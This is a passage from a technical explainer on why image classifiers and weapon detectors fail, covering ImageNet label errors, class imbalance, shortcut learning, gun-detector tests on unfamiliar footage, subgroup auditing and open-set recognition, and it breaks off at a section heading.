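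The workers therefore never chose between labels and did not know what the other classes were. Tsipras and colleagues argue that a worker who sees an object from a similar class will probably tick it, so workers are unlikely to catch the search engine's mistakes. They might well have accepted a pistol-shaped thermometer among the results for "pistol". *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), which re-annotates four other widely used datasets, corrects for a related bias, people's tendency to accept a proposed label when they are unsure.

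Some of the resulting classes make little sense. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "tiger cat". WordNet defines this as a cat with a striped coat, but the name also refers to several wild cats of Central and South America, and the class contains those too, along with actual tigers. A version of CLIP labelled 57% of the class's training pictures "tabby", 24% "tiger" and only 7% "tiger cat". In the class "canoe", all the validation pictures (the ones researchers use for testing) show kayaks.

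### Overlapping classes and the ceiling on accuracy

ImageNet has separate classes for "rifle" and "assault rifle", although an assault rifle is a rifle. Suppose a test contains 50 pictures with each label, and half of those labelled "rifle" show assault rifles. Of the 75 pictures of assault rifles, 50 are then labelled "assault rifle" and 25 are labelled "rifle", and nothing about the gun itself distinguishes the two groups. Even a classifier that recognises every gun perfectly can do no better than answer "assault rifle" for all 75, so it gets 25 wrong and scores 75% on the whole test.

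The proportions in this example are invented, but researchers have documented the problem for other pairs. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) counts "missile" and "projectile missile" as the same class, and likewise "laptop" and "notebook computer". It accepts "tub" as a label for any bathtub, but not the reverse. Its list of corrections does not include the two rifle classes.

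Pictures with several objects also limit the score a classifier can reach by recognising objects alone. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels by showing people up to eight candidate labels at once, with five people for each task. They calculated the score of a hypothetical model that knows every correct label and picks one at random. For "desktop computer" it would score 29.9%, since most of those pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Two of the best classifiers of the time scored 71.1%, because they had learned which of several correct labels ImageNet was likely to use, as well as what was in the picture.

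Tsipras and colleagues found the same thing with the pickelhaube, a spiked Prussian helmet. People usually think the main object in pictures of the helmet is the military uniform, but classifiers still label them "pickelhaube". In 650 of 2,156 pictures with several objects, most annotators chose a main object other than the official one. A classifier's high score on such a test partly reflects familiarity with how the test's creators collected pictures, which doesn't help it detect weapons at a school entrance.

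### How many labels are wrong

Estimates of ImageNet's label error rate depend on the method. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels among the 50,000 validation pictures and had people check them, which gave an error rate of 6%. But the algorithm did not flag 89% of the pictures, and expert review suggested that about 16% of those were also mislabelled. Including them raises the estimate to nearly 20%.

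Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the validation set from scratch. Seven trained annotators studied related classes together, wrote working definitions, and drew boxes around the objects that stood out. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the pictures needed more than one label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the thousand classes.

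These careful efforts do not agree very well. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to the new annotations by Volkov's group, and 15.7% according to those by Beyer's group. The two sets agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the pictures, which implies that both find an error in only about 6% of them. ImageNet's exact error rate is therefore uncertain, though nobody who has checked it thinks it is small.

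Some of this disagreement is about what a category means. For example, Volkov and colleagues say that one recurring question was "is a toy gun a toy (or a gun)?" They therefore recorded separately whether an object was a "rendition", meaning a toy, drawing or other imitation. All ten models they tested were less accurate on renditions. Accuracy fell by 9.8 percentage points for EfficientNetV2, which learned from labelled pictures, and by 2.3 for GPT-5.4. There were only 410 renditions, so the smaller drop amounts to about nine pictures and could be chance, but the larger one is harder to attribute to chance.

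Whether a weapon detector should treat a toy gun as a weapon depends on what the customer wants. A school may want an alarm for a realistic toy, but a toy shop will not. If two people labelling the training pictures answer this question differently, the classifier receives contradictory labels for objects that look the same.

### How many mistakes are really mistakes

Wrong test labels make a classifier look worse than it is. Vasudevan and colleagues had a panel of five people review all 676 apparent mistakes that a large model made on 20,000 ImageNet pictures. In 298 cases (44%), the panel decided that the model's answer was correct or debatable, or that the official label was wrong. About 40% of the remaining 378 mistakes would be obvious to anyone who knew the classes, such as labelling a photograph of dough "jigsaw puzzle".

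Label errors explained nearly half of this model's apparent mistakes. Of the remaining mistakes, 64% were confusions between similar classes, 14% involved an object that had no class of its own, like a chinchilla that the model labelled "hamster", and 8% involved an unusual example of the right class. These mistakes were scattered over many pairs of classes, most of which came up only once or twice. Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that cleaning up a few classes would not remove many of them.

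These proportions apply to a model that already got more than 96% of the pictures right, and would be very different for a weak classifier. ImageNet-LT, the long-tailed test from the previous section, uses ImageNet's labels, but a 12% error rate in those labels cannot explain why a network still got 73% of the pictures in the rarest classes wrong after retraining.

Wrong labels are most common among the pictures that classifiers most often get wrong. Guo examined the 1,892 validation pictures that 66 classifiers all got wrong, and found that 61% of those with a clear annotation had a wrong label. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object that none of the classifiers recognised. A difficult test built from a weapon detector's failures is therefore likely to contain many labelling mistakes too. Human checking can prevent this. For example, people inspected the pictures in ImageNet-A,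 which an earlier classifier had failed on, and one annotator who checked them blind estimated the error rate at 10%, about the same as ImageNet's.

The same disagreement between classifiers and labels helps auditors find errors. But deleting every picture that classifiers get wrong is risky, because they also get rare pistols wrong when the label is correct. Deleting such a picture may remove the only example of its type, the kind of picture that Feldman and Zhang found most useful to keep.

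### What wrong labels do to training

The audits mostly cover test pictures. Tsipras and colleagues expect the training pictures to have the same systematic faults, because the same procedure produced both sets, but Volkov and colleagues make no claim about the training pictures. There is some direct evidence that conflicting training labels cause errors.

Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 validation pictures also appear in the training set, always with a different label. A ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, gave the official validation label for 26.9% of these pictures, compared with 76.0% of the whole validation set. When the researchers removed the duplicates from the training data and retrained the model, the figure rose to 40.2%, so the conflicting labels had evidently caused some of the errors. But about two-thirds of the duplicates they could check had a training label that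 was also valid, for example because the picture showed two objects. When they counted any valid label as correct, removing the duplicates raised accuracy only from 80.1% to 82.1%.

A comparison between kinds of model supports the same conclusion. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled the pictures in 625 ImageNet classes. By the old labels, EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, got 90.1% of them right and GPT-4o got 76.4%. But on pictures with just one label, where the annotators had changed that label, GPT-4o got 38% right and EVA-02 got 27%. This would be expected if EVA-02 had learned the habits of ImageNet's labellers as well as how to recognise the objects.

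However, the comparison may make GPT-4o look better than it is. The annotators could see another model's suggestions while they worked, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have biased the new labels towards the answers that models trained on captions tend to give. When annotators rechecked difficult pictures where GPT-4o disagreed with them, they adopted its answer or added it to their own about half the time. GPT-4o was therefore useful for checking the annotators' labels, but accepting its answers automatically would have introduced errors in the other half of these cases.

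### Why a few wrong labels hurt a small class most

Twenty wrong labels would make up 0.5% of the 3,990 pictures in the broad "gun" class from Granada, but 10% of the 200 pistols in the fourth training set. In practice the problem is worse, because most of the wrong pictures come from the large classes.

When people confuse two objects at the same rate, the smaller class ends up with a larger share of wrong labels. If they label 1% of 9,900 phones as guns and 1% of 100 guns as phones, the "phone" class will contain 9,801 phones and one gun, so 99.99% of its labels will be correct. The "gun" class will contain 99 guns and 99 phones, so half of its labels will be wrong.

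Ordinary training hides much of the damage. Since only 1% of phones have the label "gun", the model learns to give "gun" a probability of about 1% when it meets a typical phone. The remedies for class imbalance bring the problem back. Logit adjustment in effect divides the probability of each label by that label's share of the training data, which is now 1.98% for "gun" and 98.02% for "phone". For a typical phone this gives

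$$\frac{0.01}{0.0198} = 0.505 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.99}{0.9802} = 1.010$$

Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one gives "gun" a probability of about 33%. "Phone" is still the more likely label, but a weapon detector with a 30% threshold would raise an alarm for every ordinary phone. Class-balanced sampling has a similar effect, because it shows each mislabelled phone to the model about 50 times as often as a correctly labelled one.

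This calculation assumes that the labelling mistakes are random. People are more likely to confuse objects that look alike, so wrong labels will probably cluster on the phones that most resemble guns, and the model's error on those will be larger. If a subgroup has only one picture and its label is wrong, the model can memorise only the wrong answer for that subgroup.

Checking a small class is at least quick. One person could go through all 198 pictures labelled "gun" in an afternoon and remove the 99 phones. Finding the one gun among 9,802 pictures labelled "phone" would take much longer, though it might be worth the effort if that gun is a rare type.

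### Do finer categories leave too few examples?

Dividing "gun" into pistols, revolvers, rifles and so on turns one class into several smaller ones, which are harder to learn and more easily harmed by wrong labels. This is a serious objection to using narrow categories for weapons, because there are few pictures of the rare types.

The Granada experiment partly addresses this concern. When trained on 200 pictures of pistols instead of 751, the classifier found 97 pistols rather than 98, although other changes to the training set may have made up for the missing pictures. Classes also share every layer of the network except the last, so a picture of a revolver can improve features that help the model recognise a pistol. But all the weapons in the test were pistols, and the narrower classifiers had no label for a rifle. Their better results therefore don't show how they would handle the other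 weapons that the first version was supposed to find.

A developer can keep the fine labels for training and combine them when it comes to the alarm, by adding up the probabilities of every class that counts as a weapon:

$$p(\text{weapon} \mid x) = \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{weapons}} p(c \mid x)$$

If a classifier gives "rifle" 0.3, "assault rifle" 0.3 and "umbrella" 0.4, its most likely label is "umbrella", but the total probability of a weapon is 0.6. Confusing the two rifle classes does no harm here, because either one leads to the same alarm. But *CUE* argues that training on the separate labels can still harm the features the two classes share.

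Harmless objects are easier to divide into narrower classes because developers can easily get more pictures of them. If a weapon type has only three known photographs, relabelling won't add more, so it may be better to put that type in a broader class with the weapons it most resembles. Its pictures should then keep a second label for the exact type, so that testers can tell whether the classifier finds that type or only the more common ones in the class.

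## Third explanation: cues that hold only in the training data

A classifier trained on thousands of correctly labelled pictures of a class may still fail on an unusual member of it. Training strengthens any feature that separates the classes in the training pictures, even one that has nothing to do with the object. If nearly all the cows in those pictures stand on grass, a classifier can label most of them correctly by detecting grass, but it will then miss a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls this a shortcut, defined as a rule that works on new pictures from the same source as the training data but fails on pictures that differ systematically from them.

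Backgrounds are the best-known case, but other cues can have the same effect. Standard networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. One classifier for pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to detect which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the picture, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at that hospital. It did well until researchers tried it on scans from new hospitals. The white catalogue backgrounds in the Granada experiment were probably a shortcut too, and the colour of the hand in AlgorithmWatch's thermometer test may have been another. These are natural errors, meaning that nobody caused them on purpose. They differ from errors on adversarial examples, which are images that somebody has altered, often invisibly, to deceive a classifier.

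### How a shortcut forms

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were instead of what they looked like. Shape, position and size (the moons were smaller) all separated the two classes in training, so nothing in the data favoured shape, the cue people expect to matter.

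A network's design partly determines which cue it learns. This network had separate weights for every position in the picture, so it could easily use position as a cue. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so it could not have used this cue.

Once an easy cue works, training with the usual loss does little to teach the network a better one. If grass alone raises the probability of "cow" to 0.98, the push on the "cow" score is only 0.02, compared with 0.87 for the cat mistaken for a car. The network therefore learns little more from the cow's shape. Only the few images of cows without grass still produce a large push, and a large network can memorise those one by one.

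An ordinary test cannot reveal the problem, because engineers usually split one collection of pictures at random into a training part and a test part, so a cue that holds in one also holds in the other. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that more data helps much, since more pictures from the same sources contain the same cue. They wrote this in 2020, before models such as CLIP had learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, but the argument applies to any dataset in which the cue and the object keep appearing together.

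Pictures of cows on beaches are rare, so a shortage of examples could also explain the error. The two explanations overlap, but an experimenter who controls the pictures can separate them. In *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, Sarkar (2026) built both faults into a training set of simple generated shapes. Each shape always appeared at its own horizontal position (a shortcut), and the shapes appeared in only a few of 40 possible orientations (a shortage). Sarkar detected both faults by comparing the loss across the values of each factor, on pictures where the factors varied independently.

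Adding pictures aimed at the two faults then raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%. Adding the same number of pictures with every factor varied at random raised it to 82.4%, so the diagnosis was right but wasn't needed to improve accuracy. This may be true only of toy data, because nobody can draw a random, balanced sample of all the ways a pistol might appear on camera.

### Gun detectors on unfamiliar footage

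In *CCTV-Gun*, Yellapragada, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how well handgun detectors work on footage from a different source than their training footage. They used three collections of security-camera frames. The Monash Gun Dataset has 2,857 frames of acted crime scenes, and USRT has 3,294 frames of a mock attack recorded by three cameras. The third collection, UCF, has 1,616 frames from videos of real robberies and shootings. The UCF frames are small (320 by 240 pixels), and the average handgun in them measures 16 pixels, compared with 25 in the Monash frames and 47 in USRT.

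The researchers trained each of five detectors twice, once on the real footage and once on the two staged collections combined, and tested both versions on the real footage. They measured average precision (AP), a detector's precision averaged over all levels of recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. A detection counted as correct only if its box sufficiently overlapped the box an annotator had drawn.

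| Detector | Handguns, trained on real footage | Handguns, trained on staged footage | Persons, trained on real footage | Persons, trained on staged footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 43.4 | 3.7 | 87.2 | 16.0 |
| Deformable DETR | 48.4 | 11.7 | 86.5 | 64.4 |
| DetectoRS | 54.5 | 10.3 | 89.4 | 42.0 |
| Faster R-CNN (Swin-T) | 57.4 | 6.8 | 89.4 | 17.2 |
| Faster R-CNN (ConvNeXt-T) | 56.7 | 7.7 | 89.5 | 32.5 |

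The detectors trained on real footage could be tested only on the 185 frames held back from training, while the others were tested on all 1,616. The frames also came from only 74 videos, at two frames per second. If neighbouring frames ended up in both the training and test sets, the scores for detectors trained on real footage are too high. Still, a gap of 37 to 51 points for handguns is probably too large for these differences to explain.

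It is harder to say what the detectors had relied on. The small size of the guns cannot fully explain the failures, because detectors trained on the real footage found many of them. But the staged frames contained few guns that small or that blurred, so image quality may matter more here than backgrounds or actors. The results for persons support this. Although people are large and familiar objects, AP for persons also fell sharply on the real footage, but not on USRT, which has sharp pictures. On USRT, detectors trained on the other two collections scored 83.1 to 88.2 for persons, slightly better than those trained on USRT itself.

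For handguns, AP fell even on the sharp pictures. On USRT it was 36.5 to 48.9 for detectors trained on that collection and 15.9 to 27.3 for those trained on the other two. On the Monash frames it fell from between 86.8 and 91.7 to between 47.8 and 61.2. Poor image quality cannot explain these losses, so the detectors had presumably learned something particular to the guns, rooms or camera angles in their training footage. (Labelling may account for some of the loss on USRT, where knives and shotguns counted as background.)

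Yellapragada and colleagues also tried training on staged footage first and real footage afterwards. Compared with skipping the staged footage, this lowered the AP for handguns on the real footage in four of the five detectors and left it unchanged in the fifth. Swin-T, for example, fell from 57.4 to 47.5. They suggest that the staged collections were too small to help. Still, thousands of extra frames from the wrong setting did not improve handgun detection, so more pictures do not always make a weapon detector better.

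*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence on footage for military vehicles. The study tested a CLIP-type model on identifying kinds of vehicle in three videos from Ukraine. The model was right 81% and 88% of the time in two videos but only 45% in the third, a gap the researchers link to video quality.

Newer weapon detectors are not always tested this way. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) combines two public collections into 14,336 pictures and sets aside 2,191 of them for testing, so any cue found throughout the collections also helps on the test. New footage can also introduce shortcuts. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) describes public datasets as short of Indian scenes and of weapons other than guns and knives. Its researchers therefore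 filmed blunt weapons in 15 scenes with a smartphone and took their guns and knives from a public dataset. This fills a gap, but a detector could learn to tell blunt weapons from guns by the look of the smartphone footage.

### Body pose as a cue

Some cues are worth using even though they are not part of the weapon. People tend to hold a gun in a characteristic way, and their posture remains visible when the gun is only a few pixels wide. *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (Ruiz-Santaquiteria, Velasco-Mata and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector built to test this. Existing software marks 25 points on each body, such as the neck, elbows and wrists. The detector uses these points to find the hands, cuts out the area around each one, and classifies it as containing a handgun or not. A second version also receives a stick figure of the person's posture.

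The researchers tested both versions on 300 pictures from a collection of YouTube clips that also provided part of the training data, and on 300 from the Monash dataset, which they had kept out of training. The numbers of guns and false alarms here are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Test pictures | Version | Guns found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
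| YouTube (297 guns) | Hands only | 219 | 6 | 97.3% | 73.7% | 79.1 |
| YouTube (297 guns) | Hands and pose | 249 | 22 | 91.9% | 83.8% | 83.9 |
| Monash (300 guns) | Hands only | 61 | 2 | 96.8% | 20.3% | 24.7 |
| Monash (300 guns) | Hands and pose | 101 | 11 | 90.2% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

Pose information helped the detector find 30 more guns in the YouTube pictures, including one that the hand almost completely covered. It also caused false alarms. In one picture, a harmless object and the person's posture together triggered a false alarm, while the version without pose classified every hand correctly. Average precision (AP) also rose, so a lower threshold alone does not explain both changes.

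The test probably understates the risk of relying on pose. It contained about as many guns as pictures, so it included few scenes in which nobody was armed. In a school corridor almost everyone is unarmed, and somebody filming with a phone in outstretched hands may stand much like a person aiming a pistol. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues expect phones, keys and wallets to be an important source of false alarms, but left that problem to future work.

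The pose version also lost 49 points of AP between the YouTube pictures and the Monash pictures. The researchers attribute the drop in all their detectors to differences in lighting, camera perspective and image distortion. Adding pose did not prevent the loss of accuracy under distribution shift, though the pose version still did better than appearance alone. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) also uses both cues, and adds film stills and AI-generated pictures to the training data.

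### Weak subgroups behind a good average

A detector that relies on a shortcut can score very well on a test if the shortcut works for most of the test pictures. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied this in X-rays in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They use "hidden stratification" to mean that a class contains unlabelled subgroups that a model handles differently from one another.

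Their clearest example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray, and 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had one. The researchers measured a classifier by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Precision was 90% with a drain and 60% without. The classifier had partly learned to detect the treatment. It did worse on untreated patients, who most need a correct answer because their lives may be in danger.

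A classifier can also perform poorly on a subgroup because the subgroup is rare, has less reliable labels, or differs from healthy cases only in subtle ways. A classifier for hip fractures had an overall recall of 98.1%, but 91.1% on fractures of one uncommon type and 90.0% on subtle ones. It missed about 12 of 643 fractures, and about seven of those were among the 81 of the uncommon type.

The same arithmetic applies to weapons. Suppose that 98% of the weapons in a test are ordinary and the detector finds 96.5% of them, while the other 2% are of an unusual type and it finds only 20% of those. Overall recall is

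$$0.98 \times 0.965 + 0.02 \times 0.20 = 0.950$$

In a test with 1,000 weapons, the detector finds about 946 of the 980 ordinary ones and 4 of the 20 unusual ones. A vendor could truthfully advertise 95% recall. If the detector were as good on the unusual type as on the others, recall would be 96.5%, but chance alone can move the result of a test this size by almost as much as that 1.5-point difference. Overall recall is therefore nearly useless for finding the fault, while counting the 20 unusual weapons separately reveals it. With so few of them, true recall on that type could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, which is still far below 96.5%.

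Overall recall also depends on how common the unusual type is in the test set. If that type's share rose from 2% to 20%, overall recall would fall to 81% with no change in the detector. A test set assembled years ago may easily have the wrong proportions, especially if it has a single "weapon" label and no record of the types.

### Finding subgroups that nobody has labelled

Anyone who suspects a weak subgroup can label it in the test set and measure recall on it, as Oakden-Rayner did with the fractures, but this covers only the subgroups that people have thought of. A radiologist found the chest drain problem instead by looking through the classifier's mistakes and noticing how many of the missed cases had no drain. Such an audit can easily overlook a type that occurs only two or three times.

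Software can help find some of these cues. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped all the pneumothorax pictures by how similar the classifier's features for them were. In the group with many errors, 17% of patients had a drain, compared with 84% in the group with few errors, so an auditor comparing the two would soon notice the drains. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method failed to separate the known subgroups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to a general weakness of this approach. Training makes a network ignore differences that should not affect the label, such as how the picture was taken. If one of those differences causes the errors, the affected pictures may not have similar features.

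All these methods need real pictures of the weak subgroup. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, generate the pictures instead. Their method, PromptAttack, works as follows when looking for errors on minivans:

1. An expert lists the ways in which the pictures may vary. Here they were viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations.
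2. A program picks 1,230 of these so that any three values, such as "rear view", "orange" and "forest", occur together at least once.
3. The program writes each combination as a sentence, and the image generator Stable Diffusion makes 16 pictures from it.
4. The classifier labels the pictures. Each combination gets an error score, the median over its 16 pictures of 1 minus the probability of "minivan". The median keeps one or two badly drawn pictures from deciding the result. (To look for a particular mistake, the program uses the probability of that wrong label instead.)
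5. The program ranks the combinations, and the highest scores point to possible systematic errors.

To test PromptAttack, Metzen and colleagues built classifiers with known faults. They used CLIP to tell cars from trucks, and altered each classifier so that it tended to fail on one chosen combination of colour, background and type of car. They did this for 20 of the 100 possible combinations. With 16 or more pictures per combination, PromptAttack ranked the planted fault at or near the top. Results depended heavily on the version of the image generator, and an older one did better than two newer ones because it followed the sentences more faithfully.

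The experiment also showed why the sentences need to be specific: image generators, too, produce some combinations only rarely. When the researchers asked 40,000 times for just "An image of a car", at least one of the 100 combinations appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 pictures.

With this method, Metzen and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers often labelled small orange minivans, seen from behind in a snowy forest, as "snowplow". One classifier did so for 300 of 1,000 such pictures. Changing only the colour, size, weather or background did not mislead it, so a tester who changed one thing at a time would have missed the error. The researchers think that snow and orange paint are more typical of snowplows than of minivans, and that the rear view hides the fact that the minivan has no plow. In another experiment, a classifier labelled up to 25% of generated pictures of some groups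 of older African men as "ape". Google Photos made the same kind of mistake in 2015.

Generated pictures are a weak basis for estimating how often an error happens. Metzen and colleagues collected 16 real photographs that matched the minivan description. The classifier ConvNeXt-B had labelled 1% of the generated minivans "snowplow", but it mislabelled 6 of the 16 real ones that way. The sample is very small and hand-picked, but it suggests that the error is real and that the generated pictures understated how often this classifier makes it.

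The generator may also draw the wrong object, which makes a correct classifier appear to fail. PromptAttack cannot test subgroups that the generator cannot draw or that are hard to describe in words. It therefore seems better suited to finding unusual settings for a common pistol than to testing an uncommon pistol.

Later methods try to work without the expert's list. Alblas and colleagues use a vision-language model to represent the test pictures, subtract the average for each class so that the surroundings count for more, group the results, and use a second model to describe each group. On pictures of dogs, the method picked out those they had altered with blur, rain or similar disturbances. On military vehicles, it grouped pictures by their surroundings, but the descriptions of different groups overlapped. They conclude that the method could speed up human checking but not replace it.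 One difficulty they expected was that such models are trained on few military pictures.

*GH-ESD* (2025) looks for errors on individual objects rather than whole pictures. This matters for a detector because a description of the whole scene may leave out a gun that is 16 pixels wide. The method proposes causes of error, uses a vision-language model to link each cause to a region of the picture, and then tests each cause statistically.

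### Training for the worst group

Once developers know the subgroups, they can train for the weakest one. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pictures, so a group that makes up 1% of them hardly counts. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

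Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $g$ for a group with $n_g$ training pictures, and $\ell$ for the loss on one picture. Once the worst group improves enough, another becomes the worst and training concentrates on that one.

They tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by cutting birds out of photographs and placing them on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. They also used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the smallest group was blond men. The table gives percentage accuracy on new pictures.

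| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3 | 60.0 | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| Worst-group | 97.4 | 76.9 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 95.8 | 37.8 |
| Worst-group, strong penalty | 96.6 | 84.6 | 93.5 | 86.7 |

Worst-group training alone did not improve accuracy on blond men. The network could fit every training picture, including the 1,387 of blond men, so the loss was close to zero in every group and there was little left to improve. The remedy was to add a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents the network from fitting every picture. Under that penalty, ordinary training fits the smallest groups poorly, because errors on them add little to the average loss. Its accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds fell from 60.0% to 21.3%, as one would expect from Feldman's theory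 of memorisation. Worst-group training under the same penalty made the network learn features that also worked for the small groups.

The method needs a group label for every training picture, because it computes the loss separately for each group. It does not need these labels once the classifier is in use. Labelling was easy for Waterbirds, since the researchers had chosen the backgrounds themselves. For a collection of gun photographs, somebody would have to decide which differences matter (type of gun, lighting, camera, how the hand covers the gun) and label every picture for each of them. Every extra difference multiplies the number of groups and leaves fewer pictures in each.

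*Beyond Metadata* (2026) lists several methods that need fewer group labels. Some give extra weight to pictures that a first model found hard, and others retrain only the last layer. The first approach risks giving extra weight to labelling errors, because the pictures that classifiers find hardest are often mislabelled. Other methods discover the groups automatically. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for words that strongly activate a class, groups pictures by how well they match those words, and then applies worst-group training. *UNBOX* (2026) does something similar using only the probabilities that a classifier returns, which would suit a customer who cannot look inside a vendor's system. It reports 88.6% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, about as good as Sagawa and colleagues achieved with true group labels, though the comparison is loose.

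Waterbirds is an easy test for automatic discovery because its shortcut, the background, is already known. But the background may not fully explain the errors. *CB-SLICE* (2026) examined landbirds on water that a model had labelled as waterbirds, and found that the model also got the birds' size and bills wrong. Dividing the pictures by background alone would miss that part of the error.

Removing one shortcut can also strengthen another. In a second experiment, with generated scenes, Sarkar penalised a model for reacting to changes in the background and the direction of the light. Its sensitivity to the background fell from 89.8 to 9.8 on a statistical scale, but its sensitivity to camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5. The model still became more accurate in that test, but it might not have done so with cameras in unfamiliar positions.

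## Fourth explanation: no way to answer "none of these"

The remedies for rare classes, wrong labels and shortcuts help a classifier choose the right label from its list, so they cannot help when the right label is not on the list. A classifier trained only on guns, phones and umbrellas has to call a thermometer one of the three, and it will be wrong however many pictures of those classes it has seen.

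In closed-set recognition, every object in the test belongs to a class that was in the training data. In open-set recognition, objects from new classes also appear, and the right answer for them is "none of these". *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal definition of the open-set problem. Until then, nearly all tests of recognition algorithms had been closed-set. Weapon detection is an open-set problem, because travellers carry thousands of kinds of object and no developer has pictures of them all.

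### Why softmax hides missing evidence

Suppose a picture gets scores of 4 for "gun", 2 for "phone" and 1 for "umbrella". The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so softmax gives "gun" 84%. A second picture shows something unlike anything in the training data, and its scores are each 10 points lower, at −6, −8 and −9. The gaps between the scores are the same, so "gun" gets 84% again, even though the evidence for every class is much weaker.

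The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards. It is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials:

$$S(x) = \log \sum_{c} \exp(l_c(x))$$

For the first picture this score is log 64.7, or about 4.2, and for the second it is about −5.8. A higher score means a more familiar picture, so a system that rejected every picture with a score below zero would accept the first and reject the second. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) puts a minus sign in front of the score, so unfamiliar pictures have high energy.

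The logarithm of the top softmax probability equals the top raw score minus $S(x)$. This is 4 − 4.17 = −0.17 for the first picture and −6 + 5.83 = −0.17 for the second, so the subtraction cancels the overall level of the scores. In a real example, Liu and colleagues compare a picture from a trained class with one from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The top probabilities were almost the same, 1.00 and 0.99, but the energy scores (without the minus sign) were 11.19 and 7.11, which means the sum of exponentials was about 59 times as large for the picture from the trained class.

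The training loss does not directly reward low scores for unfamiliar pictures, because adding the same amount to every class's score leaves the loss unchanged. Classifiers often give these pictures lower scores anyway, and Liu and colleagues found that the energy score detected unfamiliar pictures better than the softmax probability did.

### Open-space risk

Scheirer and colleagues describe the problem geometrically. If one number describes each object, with the training phones between 0 and 2 and the training guns between 4 and 6, a classifier with its boundary at 3 gets every training picture right. It also labels an object at 50 "gun", although that object is far from every training gun. If the score for "gun" keeps rising with distance from the boundary, as it does in a linear last layer, the object at 50 gets a higher probability than a typical gun. Its energy score is also high, so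 an energy cut-off would not reject it.

The region far from all training examples is called open space, $O$. The open-space risk of a classifier $f$ is the share of the region labelled "gun" that lies in open space:

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier answers "gun" and 0 elsewhere, and $S_O$ is a large region that contains the training guns and the open space labelled "gun". In the example, let open space be everything more than 1 away from the range of the training guns, and let the whole region end at 100. The classifier labels everything from 3 to 100 "gun", a length of 97, and 93 of that is open space, so the risk is 96%. A second boundary at 8 shrinks the "gun" region to a length of 5, of which 1 is open space. The risk falls to 20%, with no new errors on the training pictures. (The exact figures depend on where the region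 ends, and Scheirer and colleagues present this formula as only one possible definition.)

Open-set recognition then means finding the classifier that minimises the open-set risk

$$R_O(f) + \lambda R_E(f)$$

where $R_E$ is the error on the training data and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Their own method, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second boundary of this kind and adjusts both. The second boundary has a cost, since the classifier will now reject a real gun of unusual shape at 9. It also does nothing about a thermometer at 5, in the middle of the training guns.

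### Ways to reject unfamiliar objects

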